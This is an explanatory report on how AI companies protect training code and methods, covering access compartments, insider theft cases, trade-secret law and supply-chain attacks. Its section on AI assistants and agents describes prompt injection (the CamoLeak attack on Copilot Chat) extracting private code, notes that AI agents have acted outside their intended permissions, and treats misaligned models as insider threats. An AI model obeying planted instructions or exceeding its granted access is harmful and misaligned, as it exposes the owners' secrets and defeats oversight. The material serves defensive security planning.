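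The summaries also carry some risk, because a description of which data suits the recipe may hint at how the recipe works. Several such descriptions together may reveal more than any one of them, which is the compilation problem again. Whoever approves a new summary should therefore look at what SUMMIT has already received.

### How much four compartments help

A hypothetical company has 400 accounts that can read its code, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If every account can read all the code, a thief needs to compromise only one. The chance that all 400 stay safe is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that someone gets everything is about 33%.

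Suppose the company divides the code into four compartments, each with 100 accounts that can read nothing else. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that a particular compartment is compromised is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If compromises are independent, the chance that all four are compromised in the same year is 0.095⁴, or about 0.008%. This includes years in which four unconnected thieves take one compartment each, so the chance that a single thief takes all four is lower.

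The chance of losing at least one compartment is still 33%. Compartments make the typical theft smaller without making it less likely, so they work best if no single compartment is valuable on its own.

Suppose the company adds five administrators who can each read all four compartments. The chance that a thief gets at least one of their accounts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. That is roughly 60 times the chance that the thief gets into all four compartments through the other 400 accounts. The table shows how this and other additions change the total risk.

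| Added to the four compartments | Chance that all the code falls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008% |
| Five administrators, each able to read everything | 0.5% |
| Five administrators, any two of whom must act together | 0.009% |
| 20 researchers, each able to read everything | 2.0% |
| 20 researchers, each able to read two compartments | 0.04% |

In the last row, ten researchers can read compartments A and B, and the other ten can read C and D. Compromising one researcher gives a thief only half the code. If a researcher needs to combine work from two teams, giving them access to those two compartments adds far less risk than giving them access to all four.

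The example probably understates the danger from administrators, because an account that opens everything is worth more effort to attackers. If each administrator had a 1% chance of being compromised, the total chance would be about 4.9%.

The independence assumption also understates the risk, because all four compartments may depend on the same identity system. An intruder who controls that system can add a name to every list of readers. If there is a 0.2% chance of this each year, the risk rises from the original 0.008% to about 0.21%. Separate keys help if the identity system can't release them by itself.

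Most of the risk of losing everything therefore comes from accounts and systems that can read more than one compartment. After drawing its boundaries, a company should list every person and program with this access, then shorten that list before dividing the code further. Going from four compartments to eight would barely change that risk if five administrators could still read everything.

### Build systems and code search

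Some of the accounts on that list will belong to programs, such as build pipelines, which have to read every part they assemble. If one pipeline builds the whole training system, its account may be able to read all four compartments, and anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions can effectively read them too. For example, an engineer without access to ALPINE could edit a build script so that the pipeline prints ALPINE's source code in a log that everybody can read.

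The company can instead give each compartment its own pipeline, which builds finished packages from the source for other teams to use. Where the company has to combine everything, it can follow RAND's ISL3 measure of assembling the parts for a particular job and deleting the combined copy afterwards. People who can edit the final pipeline need the same scrutiny as administrators.

The reverse-engineering of Claude Code before its leak showed that packages don't hide everything. Packages also make faults harder to find, because an engineer who traces an error to another team's package can't look inside it. Someone on that team has to help, and may not understand the code that triggered the error.

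Code search can also expose restricted code. Engineers expect a search for a function name to show every place the company uses it, so the search service usually indexes all repositories. The service should check each result against the engineer's own permissions. It should also hide the names of files the engineer can't read and the number of hidden matches, since a file name like "cheaper_training_v3" reveals something even to someone who can't open the file.

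Backup software, vulnerability scanners and the tools that manage employees' laptops belong on the same list. A laptop management tool may have no permission to read any repository, but if it can install programs on every engineer's machine, whoever controls it can read whatever the engineers read.

### AI assistants and agents as readers

Suppose a product engineer asks the company's AI assistant why training recently became cheaper. The assistant searches its index for relevant passages and gives them to a model, which writes an answer. If the index covers every repository and the search uses the assistant's permissions rather than the engineer's, the passages may include the ten-line trick. The model can then explain the trick in plain English. The engineer hasn't opened any forbidden file, and the repository's access log shows nothing unusual.

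Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the cause as an intermediary with broader permissions than any single user. In the invented company, an assistant that can read all four compartments and answers anyone would raise the chance of losing everything back to about 33%, because a thief could again start from any of the 400 accounts.

Software engineers usually solve this by checking the user's permissions before the search returns anything. Each passage in the index keeps the access list of the file it came from. When the product engineer asks a question, the search covers only passages from files the engineer could open directly. The model never receives the trick, so the engineer can't extract it with a cleverly worded question.

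Checking only the finished answer is much weaker, because by then the model has read the restricted code and may have paraphrased it or rewritten it in another programming language. A filter that looks for the original lines would miss both.

A check before the search can still fail if the index has old permissions. If an engineer leaves ALPINE on Monday and the index updates its access lists on Friday, the engineer can still get ALPINE's code through the assistant for four more days. The assistant may also store an accurate explanation of the trick that it gave to an authorised researcher, then reuse it when somebody else asks a similar question. The stored answer needs the same access list as the code it was based on.

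The check doesn't help if the company has trained the assistant on restricted code, because the model may reproduce that code without searching for it. From ISL2 onwards, RAND says companies should conduct an explicit review before using documents containing insights as training data, and should keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. An assistant trained on ALPINE's code should therefore answer only people who are allowed to read that code.

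An attacker can also misuse a legitimate user's permissions. The RAND study describes CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It extracted source code and secrets from victims' private repositories through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read. Permission checks offer little protection when the victim is allowed to read the code, so the company also has to limit where an assistant can send what it reads.

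Agents need tighter limits than assistants that only answer questions. An agent told to fix a fault may read dozens of repositories, run commands and write its findings in a ticket that several teams can see. AI agents have acted outside the permissions their operators intended, so an agent's login should block access to any repository it isn't meant to read, even if its written instructions already tell it to stay out. An agent should have only the access its task requires, never more than the person who started it has, and should lose that access when the task ends. Agents working for different compartments shouldn't share memory.

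Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned ones. The draft does limit where AI-written experiments may run. The strictest areas of the network, called weight enclaves, contain the most sensitive models and accept only tested and signed code. AI-written experiments run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. This lets researchers try new code quickly while keeping it away from the weights, but it leaves research code outside the most strictly controlled areas. A company that values a training method as highly as a model would need further compartments in the wider network.

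### What division costs researchers

Measures that would greatly reduce productivity or collaboration were highly controversial among RAND's experts. The experts generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits would be worth it for a particular organisation. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of shielded and soundproofed facilities, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states.

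AI researchers, who would have to work under these rules, had little say in the discussion. The rules would be difficult for them mainly because AI research often combines ideas from different areas. Dr Chen needs to know something about the recipe to choose the best data, and the ALPINE team can't improve the recipe without knowing what data it will be used with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5's ban on working in several compartments is particularly hard to reconcile with this need to share knowledge across areas.

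Restricting access probably does more harm by hiding discoveries than by making researchers wait for summaries. Dr Chen can request a summary only if she knows what to ask about. If the ALPINE team has discovered that repeated documents harm training and she hasn't heard, she won't ask. Codewords meant to hide the work from thieves also hide it from colleagues who could use it. One team may then repeat another's failed experiment, or a mistake may survive because the one person who would have recognised it couldn't read the code.

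A company can reduce the loss of collaboration by appointing a few researchers who know two related compartments and can notice when one team's work would help the other. In the invented example, 20 such people raised the risk from 0.008% to 0.04%, which may be acceptable. Temporary access for a joint project would add even less risk if it were actually revoked when the project ended. ISL5 rules out both arrangements for the most sensitive compartments, since nobody may belong to two at once. A company therefore has good reason to reserve ISL5 for methods whose loss to a hostile state would be worse than the lost collaboration.

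Competition makes the decision harder. Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm a compromise might cause. The essay proposes that US government agencies write guidelines and give technical support for access controls on all systems holding model weights or algorithmic insights. These guidelines would reduce the disadvantage only if the leading companies followed them.

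### What developers say they do

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers have probably already adopted the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. Their own story gives some reason to doubt this judgement for ISL2, because it labels ISL1 "current best practice", and at that level any employee can open any repository. They also describe need-to-know sharing as a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organisations.

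*Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed or changed targets, describes a small "mock secure research environment" that was one of the company's candidate projects in February 2026. The environment would simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical security to show how they affected productivity. By May, initial discussions had left Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. It also postponed the project's first phase to put resources into more immediate security improvements.

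In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had put less effort into the matching physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need, begun putting them into production, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic gave no figure for the effect on productivity in the update. Isolating the machines that run finished models would also be a limited test, because running models requires much less exchange of ideas than research does.

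Anthropic removed some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't use it to judge how far the company has divided its code. Its ASL-3 protections, which cover its most capable models, are meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic's 2025 report on implementing them lists access controls among the security measures. Outsiders can't tell from that goal or that list how many employees can read a particular training method.

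Nevo wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms are now a year old and concern the protection of models, so they are weak evidence about who can read either company's code today.

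Security staff at these companies have at least helped plan for stricter rules. The acknowledgements in Thiergart and colleagues' draft list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former security chief at Google DeepMind, with a note that those listed may not endorse everything in it. The task force wants AI laboratories to be able to reach its highest level within six months of deciding to do so, but doesn't claim that any has reached it.

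Anthropic also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and plans to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI models. This could catch somebody slowly collecting material from several compartments. But if the records contain the code itself, they become another place where a thief can find everything, and the people and AI systems that search them belong on the list of accounts that cross compartments. RAND's ISL5 story has a safer arrangement, in which the staff who pass on Dr Chen's request may see that a transfer is taking place but can't read its technical content.

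## Departing employees, rewrites and trade-secret law

Every compartment has authorised readers, and any of them can repeat what they know or leave for a competitor. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, as the most serious category of threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired and drawing secrets out of somebody in conversation. The experts thought even a lone amateur could exploit a company's former employees.

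In a deliberate theft, an employee takes something, often for a new job or a company of their own. The employee can already open the files, so access lists don't help much, but copying many files leaves records. In recruitment, an outsider such as a rival or a foreign agency pays, threatens or befriends somebody inside. The recruit may only have to remember a method and repeat it, which leaves no computer record. Careless talk, such as answering a stranger's question at a conference, requires no ill will.

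Theft and recruitment can overlap. When the US Department of Justice announced further charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, it said Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring research from abroad. Ding applied to one only after copying Google's files.

The best-known court cases concern deliberate theft, probably because copied files make much better evidence than conversations. These cases are a poor guide to how often employees give secrets away by talking.

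### Linwei Ding and Google's infrastructure files

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence from Ding's trial in January 2026. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. By early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

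Ding was offering investors a reconstruction. Building it would still have required chips, a data centre and skilled engineers, since the documents covered only the infrastructure. The jury didn't have to decide whether he could have built it, because stealing a trade secret is a crime even if the thief never builds anything.

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied the documents into Apple's Notes app and then uploaded them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In the original March 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that this helped him avoid immediate detection.

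That indictment also gives the government's account of how Google discovered the uploads. In December 2023, Google detected that Ding had uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It suspended his access, searched its old network records and found the earlier uploads.

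Google therefore had records of the copying but didn't act on them for up to 19 months. Other checks failed too. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claims that Ding never told Google about his ties to two Chinese companies and that, while he was in China, an intern used Ding's badge several times to make it look as if he was at his office.

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government.

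On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company.

### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

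xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) contains allegations, which no court appears to have tried. xAI describes Li as one of its first 20 or so engineers, with access to components across its entire technology stack. It alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files, uploaded them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted logs to hide this. The same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares.

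Li resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI found the upload on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. By xAI's own account, the software had failed to prevent this one. xAI also claims that it let Li leave without further investigation because it trusted his certificate.

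The public complaint describes the stolen material only in general terms, as AI technologies better than those in ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of xAI's "entire code base". The company claims that Li admitted taking files, in writing and with his lawyer present, but then withheld the password to the account that held them.

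On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI temporary relief. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. Li could still object that complying would force him to incriminate himself. The order rests on preliminary evidence and doesn't establish that he stole anything. No later ruling on that question appears to be public.

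xAI separately sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached employees to get trade secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two former employees of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but didn't claim that the recruiter had told them to. Lin left open the possibility of claims against some of the employees themselves, as MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) notes.

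xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI amend it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A judge at this stage asks whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so the dismissal didn't decide whether any employee took code.

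Rivals can lawfully ask an engineer about past projects in a job interview, so keeping a secret depends on the engineer knowing which questions not to answer.

### From hiring to the last day

Screening at hiring would probably not have stopped either man. Ding began copying three years after he joined Google, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him, and xAI claims it already ran background checks. Employers need to ask again during employment about second jobs, new companies and foreign contacts, as the SL5 Task Force's draft standard requires for its more sensitive positions.

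Screening by nationality would be a mistake as well as a legal risk, since US law restricts discrimination by national origin. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but the engineer Anthony Levandowski is American. He left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, which grew out of the project, alleged that he had taken about 14,000 files. It became suspicious after a supplier accidentally emailed it a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, and President Trump later pardoned him.

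Monitoring should track how much confidential text leaves a laptop and where it goes, regardless of which program sends it, because monitoring only repositories would miss text in a notes app. The software should record uploads to personal accounts but block them only for code with the highest sensitivity labels, because blocking will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

When an employee resigns, the company should search their activity back to the day they first got access to the most sensitive code, which means keeping logs that long. A search of only the last 90 days would have covered the upload that xAI alleges, but it would have missed all of Ding's main uploads, which ended about eight months before he resigned.

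| When | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The day somebody resigns | Remove access to the most sensitive code and start the search of old logs |
| Before the last day | Meet the person, identify by codeword the secrets they must keep, and explain what they remain free to use |
| The last day | Collect devices, close every account, and cancel access tokens, login keys and remote sessions |
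| Soon afterwards | Change any shared passwords the person knew and watch for attempts to use the closed accounts |

An employee's access tokens may still work after the company closes their main account, so the company needs a list of each person's tokens. The same applies to contractors, although their own employer may be the only one who knows they have left.

A signed exit statement is useful evidence in a lawsuit but weak protection against theft. Prosecutors say Ding's was false, and xAI makes the same claim about Li's. The company should search its logs before asking for the signature, so that it can compare the statement with the records.

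Close monitoring can also reveal who is talking to a regulator. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US federal law on civil trade-secret claims, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employer that leaves this protection out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received notice of it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers.

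European law protects some disclosures that the American immunity doesn't cover. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive exempts people who reveal misconduct to protect the general public interest, and a separate directive protects some whistleblowers who go to the press. A company should name the permitted channels in its agreements. It should also instruct its security investigators not to read messages to lawyers or regulators, and have somebody outside the employee's chain of command handle any report.

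### What an owner must do and what others may do

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which xAI quotes in its complaint, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

Ding's lawyer argued that the documents he took didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, but the jury convicted him on every count. xAI lists confidentiality agreements, security training, background checks and disk encryption among its protective measures. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) suggests that training may also help a company show that it took reasonable care.

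Trade-secret law requires precautions that are reasonable in the circumstances, and modest precautions can meet that standard even if a thief got past them. A company at RAND's second security level might win a lawsuit over code that a criminal syndicate could steal from it. Sensitivity labels help as evidence if the company acts on them. If every employee can open a file marked with the highest sensitivity level, a defendant can argue that the company never treated it as secret.

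The second condition excludes ordinary harness code that anyone can replace from a public project, but a training recipe can meet it even if each technique in it is public. The EU directive explicitly protects information that isn't generally known in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". A log of failed experiments can also qualify.

US trade-secret law expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by examining it. The law therefore permits what Yu and colleagues did when they recovered the missing details of DeepSeek-R1's training by experiment. It may also permit a customer who buys a drone to study its memory with a tool like ZEN, unless the customer has agreed not to study it.

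Such agreements matter more in the United States, where courts have often enforced licence terms that ban reverse engineering. Under the EU's 2009 Software Directive, a lawful user may observe, study and test how a program works. The user may also decompile it (turn it back into readable code) if this is indispensable for making another program work with it. A licence can't remove either right, but the user may not use the results of decompiling to write a program that closely copies the original's expression.

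Departing employees can take their general skills with them. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't restrict somebody's new job merely because of what the person knows. Lin's restrictions on Li were based on files that Li allegedly held, and were to end once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted.

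### Compulife and collection on a large scale

Trade-secret law can protect a collection even when each item in it is public. Compulife Software sells access to a database of life-insurance premiums and runs a website where anyone can get individual quotes for free. Competitors hired a hacker, who used a program to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two postcodes. The program collected more than 43 million quotes over four days.

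In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that taking public insurance quotes could be misappropriation. The whole database could still be secret, because no person could have copied so much of it by hand. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the competitors had taken enough of the database and used improper means. In 2024 it upheld a ruling against them.

The court drew on a 1970 case in which photographers took aerial pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. Anyone could legally fly there, and the half-built plant was visible from above, but an appeals court found the photography improper because DuPont could have prevented it only by putting an expensive roof over the construction site.

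An AI company could use the same reasoning against someone who extracts its model through millions of questions. Its claim would be stronger if it capped requests per customer and its terms banned bulk collection. The reasoning is less useful against an outsider who pieces together a training method from published papers, patents and talks, because the company published those or let its staff do so, and reading them all is ordinary research.

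*Compulife* binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and its facts were unusually bad for the defendants, who had also used deception to get a copy of Compulife's software. Other courts could be more tolerant of automated collection. But outsiders can't assume that a collection is lawful to take just because each piece is public. The government uses roughly the same reasoning in classification by compilation, where it classifies a collection of individually unclassified items.

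### Clean-room rewriting

Copyright protects the way a programmer expressed something in code but not the underlying idea or method. A clean-room rewrite uses this distinction to produce a program that does the same job without copying the original's text. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The company obtains the original lawfully, for example by buying a copy.
2. One team studies it and writes a specification of what the program does, such as its inputs, outputs, file formats and responses to errors.
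3. A reviewer, often a lawyer, removes code, distinctive names and any structure that the job doesn't require.
4. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Its questions go through the reviewer in writing.
5. Testers compare the two programs' behaviour, while the reviewer checks the new code for suspicious similarities.
6. The company keeps records of who saw what.

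In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a US appeals court decided in 1992, a programmer named Arney had left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984 and secretly taken source code with him. About 30% of a program he wrote for Altai was copied from that code. Altai's management learned of this when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Management then locked the copied code away, excluded Arney from the rewrite, and had eight other programmers rewrite the program, which took about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the first version, but the courts found that the rewritten version didn't infringe copyright.

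The trade-secret claim took longer to resolve and failed because Computer Associates had sued too late under Texas law. If it had sued in time, the rewrite might not have been enough to defeat the claim. A trade secret can be an idea, so rewriting the code doesn't remove it. If a thief steals the ten-line training trick, describes it in plain English and gives the description to a programmer who has never seen the code, the new code still uses the secret. The procedure therefore has to start with a lawful copy.

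### When a model writes the new code

An AI model that reads the original and then writes the replacement does the work of both teams, with no separation between them. The same problem arises for a person working with a model. Sigrid Jin, for example, could read Claude Code's leaked source while rewriting it.

A company can restore some of the separation by using two instances of a model. The first reads the original and writes the specification. A person reviews the specification, and then the second instance writes the code in a sandbox without internet access or a copy of the original. The company can save everything the second instance received, which would be better evidence than programmers' recollections of what they saw.

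But the second instance may have learned the original during training. This is likely for popular open-source code and unlikely for code that never left a company. Leaked copies of Claude Code fall in between, since developers may collect them in training data for later models. If a program closely resembles code that its author had access to, a court may infer copying. Whether training counts as access is unsettled, as is how a company could prove that its model didn't rely on what it had learned.

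Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a Python library that detects a file's text encoding. In March 2026 he released a new version that he had rewritten with Claude Code. He also replaced the library's licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their changes, with one that allows almost any use. The library's original author objected that this wasn't a clean-room rewrite, because Blanchard knew the old code well. Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty repository and that the new code shared little text with the old. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

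Faster rewrites make these questions more pressing. Altai's rewrite took six months, whereas Sumner's port of Bun took 11 days. Workflows like Sumner's could make copyright infringement harder to prove by removing visible signs of copying. Using stolen methods would still be unlawful, but the owner would have to recognise them in the new code.

### Who owns AI-written code

US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright to a picture whose owner had listed an AI system as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. The appeals court didn't decide how much a person must contribute when working with a model. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the result to be its author. Copyright can still cover the parts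 a person wrote, creative changes to the model's output, and a creative arrangement of it.

A programmer who asks a model for a function and accepts the first answer may have no copyright in that function. One who designs the program's structure and rewrites much of the output has a better claim, though probably only to those contributions. If an AI translates a human-written program, copyright in the original also covers close translations.

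EU law is similarly uncertain, but for a different reason. Copyright protects a program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided when a program that a person writes with an AI model meets that test.

Trade-secret law does not require a human author, so code that a model wrote by itself can be a trade secret if the company keeps it private and it has value for that reason. After a public leak, however, trade-secret protection weakens as copies spread, and the company may have no copyright to rely on instead. Anthropic relied on copyright when it sent takedown notices for Claude Code, and a recipient could have replied that Claude had written the files. Nobody seems to have tested that reply in court. To be able to answer it, companies should keep a record, before any leak, of which parts their engineers designed, wrote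 or substantially changed.

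## Theft through dependencies and developer tools

An attacker can steal a company's code by tampering with software that an honest employee installs. Programmers install outside software almost every day, and much of it runs with the same rights they have, so an altered program can reach whatever the programmer can reach. The experts in the RAND study judged this route feasible even for a lone amateur. In May 2026, attackers used it in one campaign against OpenAI, GitHub and the French AI company Mistral.

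### How a poisoned package leads to stolen code

An attacker adds malicious code to something developers trust, such as a dependency or an extension for their code editor. The altered version runs on a developer's laptop or a build server, searches the places where developers' tools normally keep access tokens, passwords and keys, and sends what it finds to the attacker. The attacker uses them to log in to the code-hosting service and downloads every repository those credentials can access.

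The malware only has to steal an access token, which is a short string, so software that watches laptops for large uploads will probably miss the theft. The attacker later uses the token to copy the source code from the hosting service, and in the service's records this can look like an employee cloning repositories. A company therefore needs to watch for bulk copying at the hosting service as well as on its own machines.

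Build servers are especially useful to attackers because they often have permission to publish new versions of the company's software. An attacker who gains that permission can poison those versions too, and so reach everyone who installs them. A worm is malware that repeats this cycle automatically.

Editor extensions carry much the same risk as packages. Extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, have full access to a developer's machine, according to Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, quoted in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026). The editor can also update extensions automatically, so a developer may run altered code without choosing to install it.

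### The campaign of May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free software for building web interfaces, with more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes without using a stolen npm password. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that their code took over a build machine during a job and published the packages through TanStack's own release pipeline. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers combined an unsafe workflow, altered files in a build cache and a token taken from the running machine.

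SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the same campaign compromised more than 170 npm and PyPI packages that day, and attributes the TanStack attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP.

Mistral was among the first AI companies hit by the worm Mini Shai-Hulud. Mistral (2026) says in its security advisory that the worm reached one developer's device and led to poisoned versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. The npm versions did nothing because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version collected credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it. The npm and PyPI versions were each available for about three hours.

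The advisory covers these packages, but the attackers also got into private code. Mistral confirmed in a statement quoted by TechRadar that they had compromised a codebase management system. The company said the data involved was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

TeamPCP claimed much more, offering for sale about 450 repositories (5 GB) that it said Mistral used for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It asked a single buyer for $25,000, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* lists some of the file names, including "mistral-inference-internal", "mistral-finetune-internal" and the names of tools for finance, law and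 customer service. One name refers to a 2025 request for proposals from Pfizer.

File names are weak evidence of what the files contain. The attackers supplied a sample, which Mistral's spokesperson described as code for managing customers, subscriptions, billing figures and data exports. Leaking such code would embarrass a company and might help someone attack its website, but it wouldn't help anyone train a model.

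On 17 September 2026, somebody again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that repository names in the new listing overlapped with those from May. The seller was therefore probably offering the same files again. Neither the buyer nor the victim can check whether a stolen copy sold as "exclusive" is the only one sold.

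At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers got into a limited subset of the internal repositories those employees could open, and took "limited credential material" but no other information or code. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate, but the published account is OpenAI's own.

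The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them, so users of its Mac applications had to update by 12 June.

GitHub's loss came a week later through a product from Nx, a company that makes tools to help programmers manage large projects. In *Postmortem*, Hsu traces the attack to an Nx contributor whose machine fetched a poisoned TanStack package during a routine installation on 11 May. On 18 May, the attackers released an altered version of Nx Console, Nx's extension for VS Code. It was available for 39 minutes, during which a GitHub employee's editor installed it.

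According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, the extension then took access tokens from the employee's machine, and the attacker used stolen credentials to clone about 3,800 private repositories. That number came from the attackers. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls it "directionally consistent" with the company's investigation so far, which supports the rough size but doesn't confirm the exact count. TeamPCP allegedly asked $95,000 for the files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*.

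GitHub said it had no evidence that the attackers reached customers' own repositories, though some of its internal repositories held excerpts of support conversations. It also told customers who run its software on their own servers to prepare for more frequent security updates. A likely reason is that anyone with the source code can search it for flaws. An AI company that keeps its training code on such a server could therefore be at greater risk even if nobody has accessed its repositories.

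Other companies had similar losses. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the attack on the company stayed within its GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' systems. The company gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit.

Australian police arrested two people, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them as alleged leading members of TeamPCP. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that police estimate the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole the credentials of more than half a million users. If the charges are correct, the group's leaders did not need state backing to carry out these attacks.

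### What researchers reached inside OpenAI

In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that outside researchers had broken into a private OpenAI repository in July. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries the *Journal*'s report, says the researchers worked for Hacktron AI, a security startup. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find and report flaws.

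The researchers started with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on outside software called Discourse. Discourse depends on libheif, an open-source tool for processing images. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that libheif's developers had fixed a flaw in it about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit the flaw. That attempt failed against the forum's defences, but Claude Opus 5 came out while they were working and succeeded within a day. Deutscher dates these events to June, but the *Journal*'s dates fit the release of Opus 5.

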